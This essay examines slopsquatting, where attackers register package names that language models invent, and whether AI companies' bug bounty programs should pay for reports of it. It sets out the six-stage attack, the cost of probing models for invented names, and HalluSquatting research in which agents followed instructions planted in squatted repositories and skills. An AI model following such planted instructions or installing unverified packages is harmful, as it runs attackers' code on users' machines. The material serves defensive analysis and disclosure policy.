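# Hallucinated Package Names and Bug Bounty Scope: Security Vulnerability or Model Quality Issue?

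## How an invented name becomes an attack

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing it themselves. Public package registries let almost anyone publish under an unused name. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, publish malware under one of them, and wait for someone to install it because a model recommended it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

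Security researchers disagree with AI companies, and with each other, about what kind of fault a hallucinated package name is. One view treats it as a product quality problem, like a wrong date or an invented court case. The other treats it as a vulnerability in the product, because the answer leads to a stranger's code running on a customer's computer, which is about as bad an outcome as security teams deal with. The classification affects whether the person who reports the problem gets paid. Many companies have bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, but most AI companies' programs pay nothing for a wrong answer.

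### Registries and installation

The stores are called package registries. The two largest discussed here are PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of package names invented by five recent models, put the number of registered names at about 857,000 on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. Anyone with an email address can register a new name, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) examined the naming rules of six registries and found little beyond a permitted character set and a ban on duplicates. However, PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and both registries compare spellings to catch some names that are too close to an existing one.

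To install a package, a developer types `pip install` or `npm install` followed by the package's name. A program called a package manager looks up that exact name in the registry and downloads whatever is stored under it, along with any packages it depends on. If the registry has nothing under that name, the command fails with an error.

Installing a package can run its code as well as copy its files. For most of npm's history, a package could include scripts that the package manager ran automatically before, during or after installation. Andrew Nesbitt (2026) objected in *npm's defaults are bad* that npm allowed this for every package and all its dependencies, though very few need it, mostly those that must compile C or C++ code. According to the security company Socket, almost every worm and password stealer that hit npm from late 2025 on ran at install time, before any application had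 loaded.

npm version 12, released in July 2026, switched these scripts off unless the developer approves them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. The block extends to packages that contain no explicit script but would trigger an automatic compilation, a detail that GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had spelled out a month earlier. Two rival package managers, pnpm and Bun, already worked this way. The new default helps only those who upgrade, and it covers only the moment of installation. A package with blocked scripts still sits in the project, and its ordinary code runs as soon as the developer's program loads it.

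Whether installing a Python package runs its code depends on the package's format. pip's documentation page *Secure installs* warns that installation by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". A prebuilt package, called a wheel, runs nothing while it installs, as *Use “pip install” safely* explains, but some packages come only as source code that the user's machine has to build. Building can always run arbitrary code, and pip may start a build even when the user asked only for a download, which zahlman's post *Python packaging* warns the public about at the top. The publisher picks the format, so an attacker can leave out the wheel, and then only users who have told pip to refuse source packages avoid the build.

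### The attack, stage by stage

Churilov divides slopsquatting into six stages, following an earlier threat model by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues. A real but harmless case helps illustrate them. In April 2026, Churilov tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking it for a tool that draws a diagram of an existing database. The model answered that the user should first convert the database's structure into a text format called DBML, and recommended a nonexistent npm package, `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`, with a link to its supposed page.

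The case is harmless because the invented name begins with `@dbml`, a scope that someone already publishes under. On npm, a scope is a prefix that starts with @ and belongs to one user or organization. According to npm's *scope* documentation page, only the owner can add packages to it, so no outsider can claim the invented name.

1. The attacker probes the model. This means sending it programming questions in bulk, collecting the package names in the answers and looking each one up in the registry. Churilov's own sweep, just under 200,000 answers from five models, cost about $1,160 in usage fees. The DBML package would turn up on the resulting list of missing names.

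2. The attacker registers a missing name and uploads a malicious package under it. Registration is free. With the DBML name the attack dies here, since npm would reject the upload. An invented name without a scope has no such protection, and PyPI has no scopes at all. The rest of the chain supposes that the attacker picked a name of that sort.

3. A developer somewhere asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question. The attacker has had no contact with this person and does not need to know who it is.

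4. The model answers with the same invented name. This is a matter of odds. In Churilov's data between 3.6% and 5.0% of package references were hallucinated, depending on the model, and the attacker needs one particular name to come up again.

5. The developer runs the install command and the package manager fetches the attacker's package. Where a coding agent is at work, meaning an AI system that runs commands itself, nobody has to type anything.

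6. The malicious code runs, either during installation or when the developer's program first loads the package.

The error in the fourth stage delivers malware only if the second stage has already happened. Otherwise, the command fails and the developer is irritated for perhaps a minute. The model and its answer are the same in both cases.

The timing also undermines the most obvious remedy, checking that a recommended package exists. The check protects people only until an attacker registers the name, after which it passes. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) calls this an illusion of verification. It adds that a determined attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a matching code repository, so even a developer who inspects the package may be satisfied.

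The attacker does not break into anything. In Churilov's threat model, the attacker has no access to the AI company's systems, does not tamper with the model, and uses the registries only in ways open to the public. The registry stores what a user uploaded, and the package manager fetches what a user requested. Only the model's output is wrong, and everybody expects language models to make this kind of error from time to time. Most of the disagreement over classification starts from these facts.

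### Whose mistake the attacker uses

Slopsquatting has two older relatives, and the easiest way to tell the three apart is to ask who slipped up.

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a package under a slight misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for developers to make that typo. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) gives the example of *loadsh*, which swapped two letters in the name of the popular package *lodash*. It also mentions a researcher whose deliberately misspelled test packages drew around 45,000 downloads over several months.

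Dependency confusion exploits how a company has set up its tools. Suppose a firm keeps a private package, at version 1.2.0, on its internal registry, and an attacker publishes a package with the same name on public npm as version 99.0.0. As Nesbitt explains, some configurations check both registries and choose the higher version number, so the firm's machines fetch the attacker's copy even though the developer typed the right name. Alex Birsan made the technique famous in February 2021 by using it to get into more than 35 companies, and earned over $130,000 in bounties for the work.

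In slopsquatting, the model gets the package name wrong, while the developer copies it correctly and the package manager looks in the right registry. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) similarly distinguishes it from typosquatting, which relies on user mistakes rather than AI mistakes.

Many defenses against misleading packages compare a new name with well-known ones, and Jiang and colleagues define the whole threat as a name that mimics a trusted resource. An invented name doesn't have to mimic anything and may just sound like a package that ought to exist. But of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were a single character away from a registered package, so a similarity check could catch about half of them.

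Nesbitt has also suggested that slopsquatting and dependency confusion could combine. Models learn from code scraped off the internet, some of which leaked from companies and refers to their private packages. A name that looks invented might therefore be the real name of a company's internal package, and the model might suggest it to that company's own developers. Nesbitt calls the idea speculative and knows of no documented case.

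### The first warning and the name

On June 6, 2023, Bar Lanyado (2023), then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, warned of what he called "AI package hallucination" in *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?*. He had asked ChatGPT's underlying model popular how-to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The model recommended at least one unpublished package in response to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser, and more than 80 of 227 questions about Python.

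Lanyado then simulated the attack. The model recommended a nonexistent npm package for connecting to a certain database, and Lanyado published a package under that name. When asked again in a second conversation, as an unsuspecting user might ask, the model recommended the same package. Installing it ran a script that sent the machine's name and a folder path to a server. Because Lanyado's team played both attacker and victim, the demonstration showed that each step of the attack worked, but not whether strangers would install the package.

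By Nesbitt's account, the name came almost two years later, in April 2025, from a conversation with Seth Larson, security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing registries' logs of failed requests, which record every missing package that someone tried to install and so would show which invented names were most worth squatting on. Nesbitt, who created the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms, said the attack needed a good name. Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", the common insult for AI output, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Gooding's article for Socket used the term on April 8, and on April 12 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Nesbitt's post on his blog, including its description of slopsquatting as "the AI brother of typosquatting".

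### What happens to a report

A researcher who finds an AI product recommending a package name that is still free to register can report it to the company's bug bounty program, if there is one. The program's published scope lists the products outsiders may test and the kinds of findings that qualify. Many companies run their programs through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives the reports and often sorts them.

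This sorting is called triage. In HackerOne's version, described in *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system reads each new report, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. It may pass the report to the validation team, leave it to a human analyst or, if its confidence is high enough, close it. If the report stays open, an analyst describes the problem's impact and how to reproduce it, then proposes a severity under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10. A table in the program's rules determines the suggested payment. The company can still change the verdict.

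Unsuccessful reports get one of several labels, which matter to researchers because they can affect their reputation score on the platform. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report earns 7 points, one marked "not applicable" loses 5, and spam loses 10. An "informative" report leaves the score unchanged. The label means that the report contains valid information that "doesn't require action", and HackerOne notes that programs use it both for submissions outside their scope and to signal that they accept the risk. A researcher whose report is marked informative may therefore not learn whether the company considers the issue out of scope or accepts the risk. HackenProof, a smaller platform, has separate labels for useful reports that need no immediate fix and for issues outside the program's focus, according to its *Reports basics*.

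AI companies also have a separate channel for complaints about what a model says. In 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty rules on Bugcrowd barred reports of model issues, offered no money for them and directed people to a feedback form on model behavior. OpenAI (2025) made a similar distinction in its policy on CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities. The policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes. It explicitly excludes "model hallucinations" and directs them to other channels. OpenAI also runs a second bounty program for AI-specific dangers and can move reports between the two programs, depending on scope and on which team owns the problem (OpenAI, *Safety Bug Bounty*).

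## What bounty rules say about hallucinations, and how ten organizations answered one report

AI companies' bounty rules use "hallucination" sometimes to mean that a model pretended to do something, such as run a command or reveal its hidden instructions, and sometimes to mean that it gave a factually wrong answer. An invented package name differs from both because someone can register the name and turn the error into a download. None of the rules below mentions this case, although some are broad enough to cover it.

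### Rules about pretending

In July 2024, OpenAI's rules for its security bounty listed "Model Hallucinations" as out of scope. The three examples given were the model pretending to do bad things, pretending to give answers to secrets, and pretending "to be a computer and execute code".

A chatbot asked to act as a Linux terminal will print a convincing list of files, and a bug hunter who thinks the files are real may report a break-in at OpenAI. The next passage of the rules addressed a related mistake, which is to report code running inside ChatGPT's sandbox as a break-in. ChatGPT is designed to run Python code in this sealed-off environment. OpenAI told anyone who believed they had escaped the sandbox to include the output of a particular system command, and showed what that output looks like from inside.

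In December 2024, Microsoft's bounty rules for Copilot, its AI assistant, similarly excluded "Model Hallucination attacks" in which the model only appears to run code or "supposedly" leaks its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its model. The word "supposedly" suggests that Microsoft, too, had fabricated output in mind.

Both rules spare the company from investigating events that never happened. They fit an invented package name badly because the model's statement, though also false, can lead to a real download.

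### Rules about wrong answers

In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* used the word hallucination in its everyday sense. They put "misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session" out of scope, including hallucinations, and directed people to report it through a separate channel. The rules accepted some prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads so that the model follows them. These qualified if the model's response fed into decisions that directly affected victims.

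Google's distinction therefore depended on who was harmed. A researcher who gets Gemini to say something false in a private chat has harmed nobody. An invented package name also appears in the user's own session, so the exclusion covers it if read literally, but in this case the user is the victim and the attacker is someone outside the session.

In October 2025, Google moved AI products into a separate bounty program. The program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google said a reward program was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked people to use the reporting functions inside its products, which can include information about the model and context. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*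 lists hallucinations among the exclusions.

The program defines what it accepts mostly by outcome. SecurityWeek lists attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without approval, or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment, with rewards of up to $20,000. A squatted package could plausibly cause any of these. Google's rules therefore lead to different answers depending on whether the reporter starts from the wrong name or from the damage. An earlier version offered a way around this problem by explicitly inviting reports of unlisted flaws in AI tools if they met the program's general standards for a security or abuse issue (Google, 2023).

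### Rules about everything a model writes

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have rules wide enough to exclude an invented name whatever "hallucination" means.

OpenAI's 2024 security rules excluded issues related to "the content of model prompts and responses" unless they had "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". OpenAI reasoned that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. The company was still quoting the exclusion in May 2026, by then for both of its bounty programs.

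The second of those programs looks more promising for slopsquatting. OpenAI (2026) announced it on March 25 for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities, and the announcement does not mention hallucinations. The program covers third-party prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also covers other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the report shows "plausible and material harm". Beyond the listed categories, OpenAI may pay case by case for flaws that open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The program includes OpenAI's coding agent Codex and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Under these rules, a report about Codex installing a squatted package has a chance. The remediation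 condition could be hard to meet, since OpenAI has argued for years that model behavior lacks discrete fixes.

Anthropic's rules of May 7, 2026 limit the bounty to vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code" and exclude issues with model content and responses, "including jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations". The rules do not define "hallucinations". Given the rest of the list and its heading about model safety, Anthropic probably meant false statements, but nothing restricts the word to that meaning. Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure program the same day, which had excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses" without mentioning hallucinations.

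Anthropic's rules also exclude "dependency hijacking", again without defining the term, so a report about an invented package could fail even without the hallucination rule. Another provision covers a mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that lets it edit files without asking. If other software then executes an edited file, Anthropic holds the user who switched on the mode responsible.

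xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, shares a bounty program with the social network X. Since March 2025, X has had a one-line rule that "Model issues are out of scope" and belong with the safety team at safety@x.ai. Earlier versions sent people to an online feedback form. The rule doesn't use the word "hallucination", and the examples of model safety issues in xAI's own security contact file are prompt injection and jailbreaking.

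The same program has a much more precise rule for dead links written by people. X rejects reports of broken links in its blog posts, press releases and support articles if the links lead to an unclaimed X account or to a place an attacker couldn't use to get a file onto the victim's computer. So a dead link in a support article might qualify if an outsider could claim the address and serve a download from it. That is very close to slopsquatting, except that an employee made the mistake. X treats a report of the same mistake by Grok as a model issue.

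### How common the exclusion is

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors listed by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each vendor's policy on bounty platforms, in the files that websites use to publish security contacts, and through web searches. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors.

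The other 168 had at least a contact address, but only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant passages from those 48 into 422 pieces and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two of them sorted the same 100 pieces independently. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. (Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 would be perfect.)

The policies contained 140 mentions of particular kinds of AI problem, each marked as in or out of scope. Some of the counts were:

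| Type of problem | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The study's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but the counts support the 14% given later in the text. Dividing one by six instead of seven gives 17%.

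Whether the figure is 83% or 86%, it is a share of mentions, not of companies. At most seven of the 264 AI vendors had a rule on hallucinations, and those that did nearly always excluded them. Piao and colleagues did not separate invented identifiers from other hallucinations, and their study can't show what the other vendors would do with a report.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI problems may still fix them. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent on AI problems, including Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Yet Cursor had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

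Among the vendors that explained their exclusions, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected of a model, and five said that results could not be reproduced. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Amazon wrote that hallucinations and harmful output had "no clear application security impact".

How a policy described a problem also made a large difference to whether it was in scope. When a policy defined a problem by the security goal it violated, such as unauthorized access to data, the problem was in scope 91% of the time. Piao and colleagues contrast this with problems described by a buzzword or by consequences outside traditional security, and give hallucination as an example. A report on slopsquatting can honestly use either description. But the wording can only help so much, because those security goals mostly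 concern the vendor's own systems, while a squatted package runs on the user's machine.

### Ten replies

In the first half of 2026, Spira, Cohen and colleagues in effect tested how organizations apply these rules. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) extends slopsquatting to GitHub repositories and skills (add-on packages of instructions for AI assistants), which AI agents also fetch by name. In this attack, which the paper calls HalluSquatting, the attacker registers a name that a model has hallucinated and plants instructions for the agent there. Several agents in the researchers' own test setups followed the instructions and ran the attacker's code.

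Before publishing in July, the researchers reported their findings to eleven organizations. They published replies from ten of them. The eleventh, the assistant project ZeroClaw, had not answered. The reports may have differed, since some recipients deal only with repositories and others only with skills.

| Organization | Its part in the attack | Reply in 2026 | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
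| GitHub | Hosts repositories | February 4 | Out of scope, no reward | Anyone may create a repository under a free name; the risk comes from models and agents |
| Cline | Coding assistant | March 4 | Will consider warnings or guardrails | Hallucination and prompt injection are risks in any use of language models |
| Cursor | Coding assistant | March 23 | Ineligible for a bounty | The program excludes asking the AI to run untrusted instructions |
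| Google | Models and a coding agent | April 22 | Filed a bug with the product team | None; the team will decide whether a fix is required |
| OpenAI | Models | May 6 | Out of scope | The issue concerns the content of prompts and responses |
| OpenClaw | AI assistant | May 6 | Closed as out of scope | A trusted operator installed the skill |
| Anthropic | Models | May 7 | Closed as informative | Rules exclude hallucinations, third-party products and dependency hijacking |
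| xAI | Models | May 7 | Out of scope | Hallucination and prompt injection are model-level issues |
| ClawHub | Marketplace for skills | May 16 | Evaluating mitigations | The risk is real, but a squatted name alone does not get past its checks |
| NanoClaw | AI assistant | May 23 | Not a vulnerability | The damage stays inside an isolated container, as designed |

Seven organizations turned the report down and three took it up as possible product work. None of the ten replies offered a reward.

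Only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI based their arguments on the nature of model output. OpenAI repeated its rule about the content of prompts and responses, and its exception for a verifiable security impact on a service in scope, which the attack lacked because the damage fell on users' machines. OpenAI might instead have treated the report as third-party prompt injection under its safety program, but the attack would have had difficulty meeting the 50% threshold. With OpenAI's models, the attacker's code ran in 35% of attempts in one application and 40% in another, although a version that leaked the user's conversation worked every time. Spira and colleagues also told security engineers at OpenAI about their findings, but mention no result.

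Anthropic gave three reasons for rejecting the report, any of which would have been enough. The first was its exclusion for hallucinations. It described the problem as "hallucination of resource identifiers", so whoever handled the report recognized that this was not an ordinary wrong answer but applied the exclusion anyway. The other two reasons were that the applications belonged to other companies and that squatting on a name counted as dependency hijacking.

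xAI called the work a "novel attack pattern" and praised the research. It then sorted hallucination and prompt injection together as "model-level issues rather than infrastructure or application vulnerabilities". Its published rule says only "model issues", so the reply shows how broadly xAI reads that phrase.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also alike in having supplied only the models. Spira and colleagues ran their complete attacks in applications that none of the three makes, such as Cursor, GitHub's Copilot Chat and OpenClaw. Google had supplied both a model and an application, its command-line coding agent Gemini CLI, and it filed a product bug even though its bounty rules are no more favorable to reports about hallucinations. Filing a bug commits Google to very little, but it puts the report in front of people who could change the product. OpenAI and Anthropic might answer differently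 if someone demonstrated the same attack on Codex or Claude Code.

GitHub answered as a repository host, saying that the attack bypassed no control on GitHub.com and did not need access to any victim's repository. GitHub also makes Copilot, and Copilot Chat was among the applications that fetched a squatted repository, but the reply did not discuss Copilot as a product. The researchers listed Copilot Chat among the applications whose vendors they still planned to inform.

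NanoClaw also argued that its product was working as designed. Its security model assumes that anyone with access to an agent can take all the data the agent can reach, so it isolates agents from each other and from the host computer. By this reasoning, the attack confirmed the need for this isolation. The defense is limited, since it concedes that an attacker could take whatever data the user had given that agent.

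Cursor and OpenClaw treated trusting the material as the user's decision. Cursor counted a request to clone, or copy, an untrusted repository as a request to run untrusted instructions. In the experiments, however, the user gave only the name of a well-known project, and the assistant filled in the wrong owner. Cursor's exclusion is probably recent, because Piao and colleagues found no mention of AI vulnerabilities in its policy in 2025.

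OpenClaw's security policy treats a skill as trusted once the person running the assistant has installed it, so what the skill does afterwards is not considered a vulnerability. A prompt injection qualifies only if it also bypasses a separate protection, such as a sandbox or an approval step. OpenClaw found no such bypass in the report.

ClawHub reached a rather different conclusion ten days later, although its code sits under OpenClaw's own GitHub account. It agreed that "hallucinated or model-normalized identifiers represent a supply-chain risk", but it assigned the risk that an assistant turns a request into the wrong name to the assistant's software. It would consider the marketplace itself directly vulnerable only if a malicious skill got past its checks. The researchers' work did not test those checks because, for ethical reasons, they had published harmless copies of real skills.

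ClawHub also gave the most concrete list of possible changes. It was considering reserving high-risk names, checking new skills for names close to existing ones, and making assistants search for a skill before installing it. Cline was less specific, offering product updates that might "display warnings or put guardrails around this behavior".

### Where the redirected reports went

Many of the organizations attributed the fault to others. GitHub pointed to models and agents, Anthropic pointed partly to other companies' applications, and ClawHub pointed to the software that requests the skill. Piao and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty and recommended that application makers either run a disclosure program and forward relevant reports to the model provider, or say publicly which AI services they use and where to report problems with them. None of the ten organizations offered in its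 reply to forward the report to another organization.

Anthropic and xAI did send the researchers to other addresses within the same company. Anthropic's was modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, which it describes as a contact for "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns". The researchers wrote to it and had received no reply when they finished their paper. Anthropic's paid program for model problems, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get forbidden answers on many subjects past its safety filters. A made-up package name in an ordinary programming answer breaks no content policy, so it doesn't clearly fit that program.

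xAI's safety team answered on May 19, twelve days after the bounty program had turned the report away. The message, which Spira and colleagues reprint, was a standard acknowledgement. If the report concerned the exploitation of AI models, for example through jailbreaks or prompt injection, xAI was processing it and would get in touch if it needed more information. Security vulnerabilities, it added, should go to the bug bounty program on HackerOne.

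## The case for keeping invented names out of security bounties

A company that rejects a report about an invented package name may mean that the problem isn't a security vulnerability, or that the problem is real but a bounty is a bad way to deal with it. Exclusion rules often don't make clear which the company means.

The difference matters to the person who sent the report. If there is no vulnerability, the security team has nothing to fix and can close the case. But if a bounty is just the wrong way to handle the problem, someone at the company still has to deal with the risk.

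Some companies decide separately whether a problem is a vulnerability and whether to pay for reports of it. Through its safety program, OpenAI pays for reports of some risks that it doesn't class as vulnerabilities. About 16% of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined accept vulnerability reports through disclosure programs but don't pay for them.

Of the 26 reasons vendors gave that study for excluding AI problems, fifteen were that there is no vulnerability, seven were that vulnerabilities are difficult to reproduce or patch, and four were that the risk is low and acceptable, which GitHub described as a "security/usability trade-off".

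### No break-in

Security teams traditionally look for a failed control that let someone read data or make changes without permission, or knock a service offline. A slopsquatter does none of this to the AI company, so the company has no intrusion to find in its logs.

Piao and colleagues make a comparison with spell checkers that supports the companies' position. Nobody expects the maker of a spell checker to stop it from improving the grammar of an abusive or false text. On this view, the main difference with AI is that people now expect its makers to prevent more kinds of harm.

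The obvious reply is to judge a flaw by its outcome. Piao and colleagues also describe this position, under which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Software companies pay for flaws that harm only their customers, so a flaw can belong in a bounty program even if it leaves the company's own servers untouched. Google has a bounty program for its Chrome browser, which runs on other people's computers, and in 2025 it added rewards for problems in Chrome's AI features, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

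But a serious browser bug usually lets a web page do something the browser was built to prevent. Chatbot companies don't promise that every package their chatbot mentions exists, and they usually warn that it makes mistakes. The argument for excluding invented names is therefore sound for a program that covers only the company's own infrastructure. It is weaker for a coding agent on a customer's machine, where it depends on what the company says the agent will prevent. If the agent is supposed to ask before running unfamiliar code and a squatted package bypasses that check, a security control has failed.

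### The user's decision

In the chatbot version of the attack, a person has to type the install command, and could first check the package's author and age or decide not to install it. The company supplied advice, with a disclaimer, and the user acted on it.

Even people who want broader bounties find this persuasive. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes rewards for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, but excludes simple user error, giving the example of relying on hallucinated information in a critical situation. However, it proposes that companies eventually pay for hallucinations, once they are so rare that internal testing no longer finds new ones.

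Security teams don't normally dismiss a flaw because the victim has to do something, though. The standard severity scale has a field for attacks that need a user's participation, and that requirement lowers the score without disqualifying the report. Google's AI bounty even covers some phishing, which works only if the victim falls for it. SecurityWeek reported that an attack can qualify if it plants persistent HTML on a Google-branded site where other users will see it, with no warning that the content came from a user. Google also has to find the attack convincing. Presumably Google's name on the page makes the fraud believable, and an assistant's recommendation can make a package believable in the same way.

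The user may also have less choice than it seems, since checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered it. A developer who reads an answer and copies a command still has some chance to notice a problem, so it is fair to rate the flaw as less severe. When an agent installs packages by itself, the developer doesn't get that chance. Spira and colleagues consider it increasingly impractical to rely on human checks, because people already use agents widely and the agents are becoming more autonomous.

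### Someone else's registry and someone else's malware

A bounty is supposed to buy information that the buyer can use. A criminal wrote the malicious package, and a public registry such as npm hosts it under a name that anyone could have registered. An AI company that learns of the package can warn its users and pass the report on, but it can't delete the package or suspend the account behind it.

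This argument is good when applied to the malware but weak when applied to the model's recommendation. It is well known that anyone can register a package name, so a product that sends people to registries has to account for that. Companies paid Birsan for dependency confusion attacks that also used public registries as designed, although they were paying for mistakes in their own configuration. The AI company is similarly responsible for what its model recommends.

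The whole problem is harder to hand to the registries because there is no malicious package to remove until someone registers the invented name. Before then, the only thing wrong is the model's answer. A registry could still block the name in advance, but only if it knows about it.

Reporting invented names to the registries can also be difficult. In April 2026, Churilov tried to report the names that all five tested models had invented. PyPI's security team and the company Socket reviewed the list. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support portal sent reports about the registry to a bug bounty program that Churilov considered unsuited to academic disclosure.

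### Thousands of names at fifty cents each

A bounty program pays for reports of flaws so that the company can fix them. With invented names, there is no single flaw to fix, and reports are extremely cheap to produce. Churilov's $1,160 sweep found 2,282 distinct names, 1,746 for PyPI and 536 for npm, at about 51 cents each. The two cheapest models to run, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, together produced 1,005 distinct names for about $105, or roughly ten cents each.

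Bounties are far higher. Google's program for its open-source software pays $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. OpenAI's safety program has a minimum of $250, which was also its average payment over the three months before *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared. By mid-June 2023, OpenAI's original bounty program had accepted 50 reports and paid an average of about $786, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*.

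The table applies these amounts to Churilov's list. The last column is the total divided by 25, the number of names that someone registered within about six months.

| Payment per name | Basis | Total for 2,282 names | Multiple of the $1,160 cost | Cost per name later registered |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | Google's open-source minimum | $228,200 | 197 | $9,128 |
| $250 | OpenAI's safety minimum | $570,500 | 492 | $22,820 |
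| $786 | OpenAI's average in 2023 | $1,793,652 | 1,546 | $71,746 |

The five models belong to four companies, so no single company would owe the whole amount. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest error rate per package mention, invented 605 distinct names. At $250 each, bounties for those names would total $151,250.

Many of the names can't be registered, and a sensible program would pay only for those that can. This doesn't change the result much. If only one name in ten could be registered, the sweep would find 228 of them at a cost of about $5 each, and they would still bring in $57,000 at the $250 rate. The researcher's labor would add to that cost, but most of the work is automatic.

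The company would get very little for its money. Nobody registered most of the names on the list during those six months, and at least some of the 25 registrations may have come from researchers or defenders. A company that wanted such a list could also make its own, since Churilov's entire sweep of five models cost less than five of OpenAI's minimum payments.

Someone would also have to check the submissions. Churilov's earlier versions had 3,445 candidate names, about a third of which failed closer inspection. Some were scraps of code that the extraction program had mistaken for names, some were not valid in any registry, and others belonged to packages that already existed. Bounty hunters working in a hurry would probably submit lists with more errors.

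Bounty programs already have trouble with reports that take little effort to produce. Poireault reported that on October 1, 2026, Google suspended its open-source program until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". In June, Apple had begun limiting how many reports each researcher could have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new submissions because of the number of AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

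None of this requires a company to reject every report about invented names, because it doesn't have to pay for each name separately. Google's abuse rules of March 2025 already denied rewards for issues the company knew about. Under a similar rule, a company could treat "our assistant recommends packages without checking them" as one flaw, pay the first person to report it and close later reports as duplicates.

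The same rule would also disqualify most new reports. Lanyado publicized the general problem in June 2023, so a company can reasonably say it already knows about it. A reporter would need something more specific, such as an agent that skips a required check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly argues that as AI makes possible flaws easier to find, bounty programs in general have more reason to distinguish weak reports from those that reduce the work of actually fixing something.

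A single name can occasionally be worth reporting. Spira and colleagues asked an AI assistant, running on four different models in turn, to install the second most downloaded skill in a public marketplace. One unregistered name accounted for 38 of the 40 attempts, and the assistant never installed the right skill. Reserving that name would protect nearly everyone who makes the same request. A program could pay for a report like this one even though the cost argument rules out a price list for names. Google's suspension left its open-source program open to supply-chain reports, so an overloaded program can still accept the kinds of reports it values.

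### Answers that change

Bounty rules are written for bugs that a second person can reproduce. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different package name the next time. Piao and colleagues found that Meta excludes AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Google's 2026 changes moved further toward short reports with "concrete proof that a bug exists" and a way to reproduce it, according to Security Affairs.

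The model itself may also change. During Churilov's tests, DeepSeek's service returned the identifier of a different model from the one he thought he was testing. An analyst who tries to confirm a report a week later could be testing a different model without knowing it.

Randomness alone is manageable. If a name appears in a share *p* of answers, and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A name that appears in 10% of answers has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 attempts. Churilov's answers cost about 0.6 cents each on average, so 30 attempts would cost less than 20 cents.

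OpenAI's safety rules accept high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result isn't a "one-off fluke", as quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The essay calls the program's separate 50% threshold for hijacked agents far too high, because some flaws could do serious damage even if they worked in only one scenario.

A 50% threshold is particularly unsuited to slopsquatting because the attacker doesn't care which user gets the bad answer. If 10,000 people ask a question and the model gives a squatted name in 10% of its answers, about 1,000 people will see it. A bounty program could ask for the measured rate and an estimate of how many people ask the question, although outsiders will rarely know the second number.

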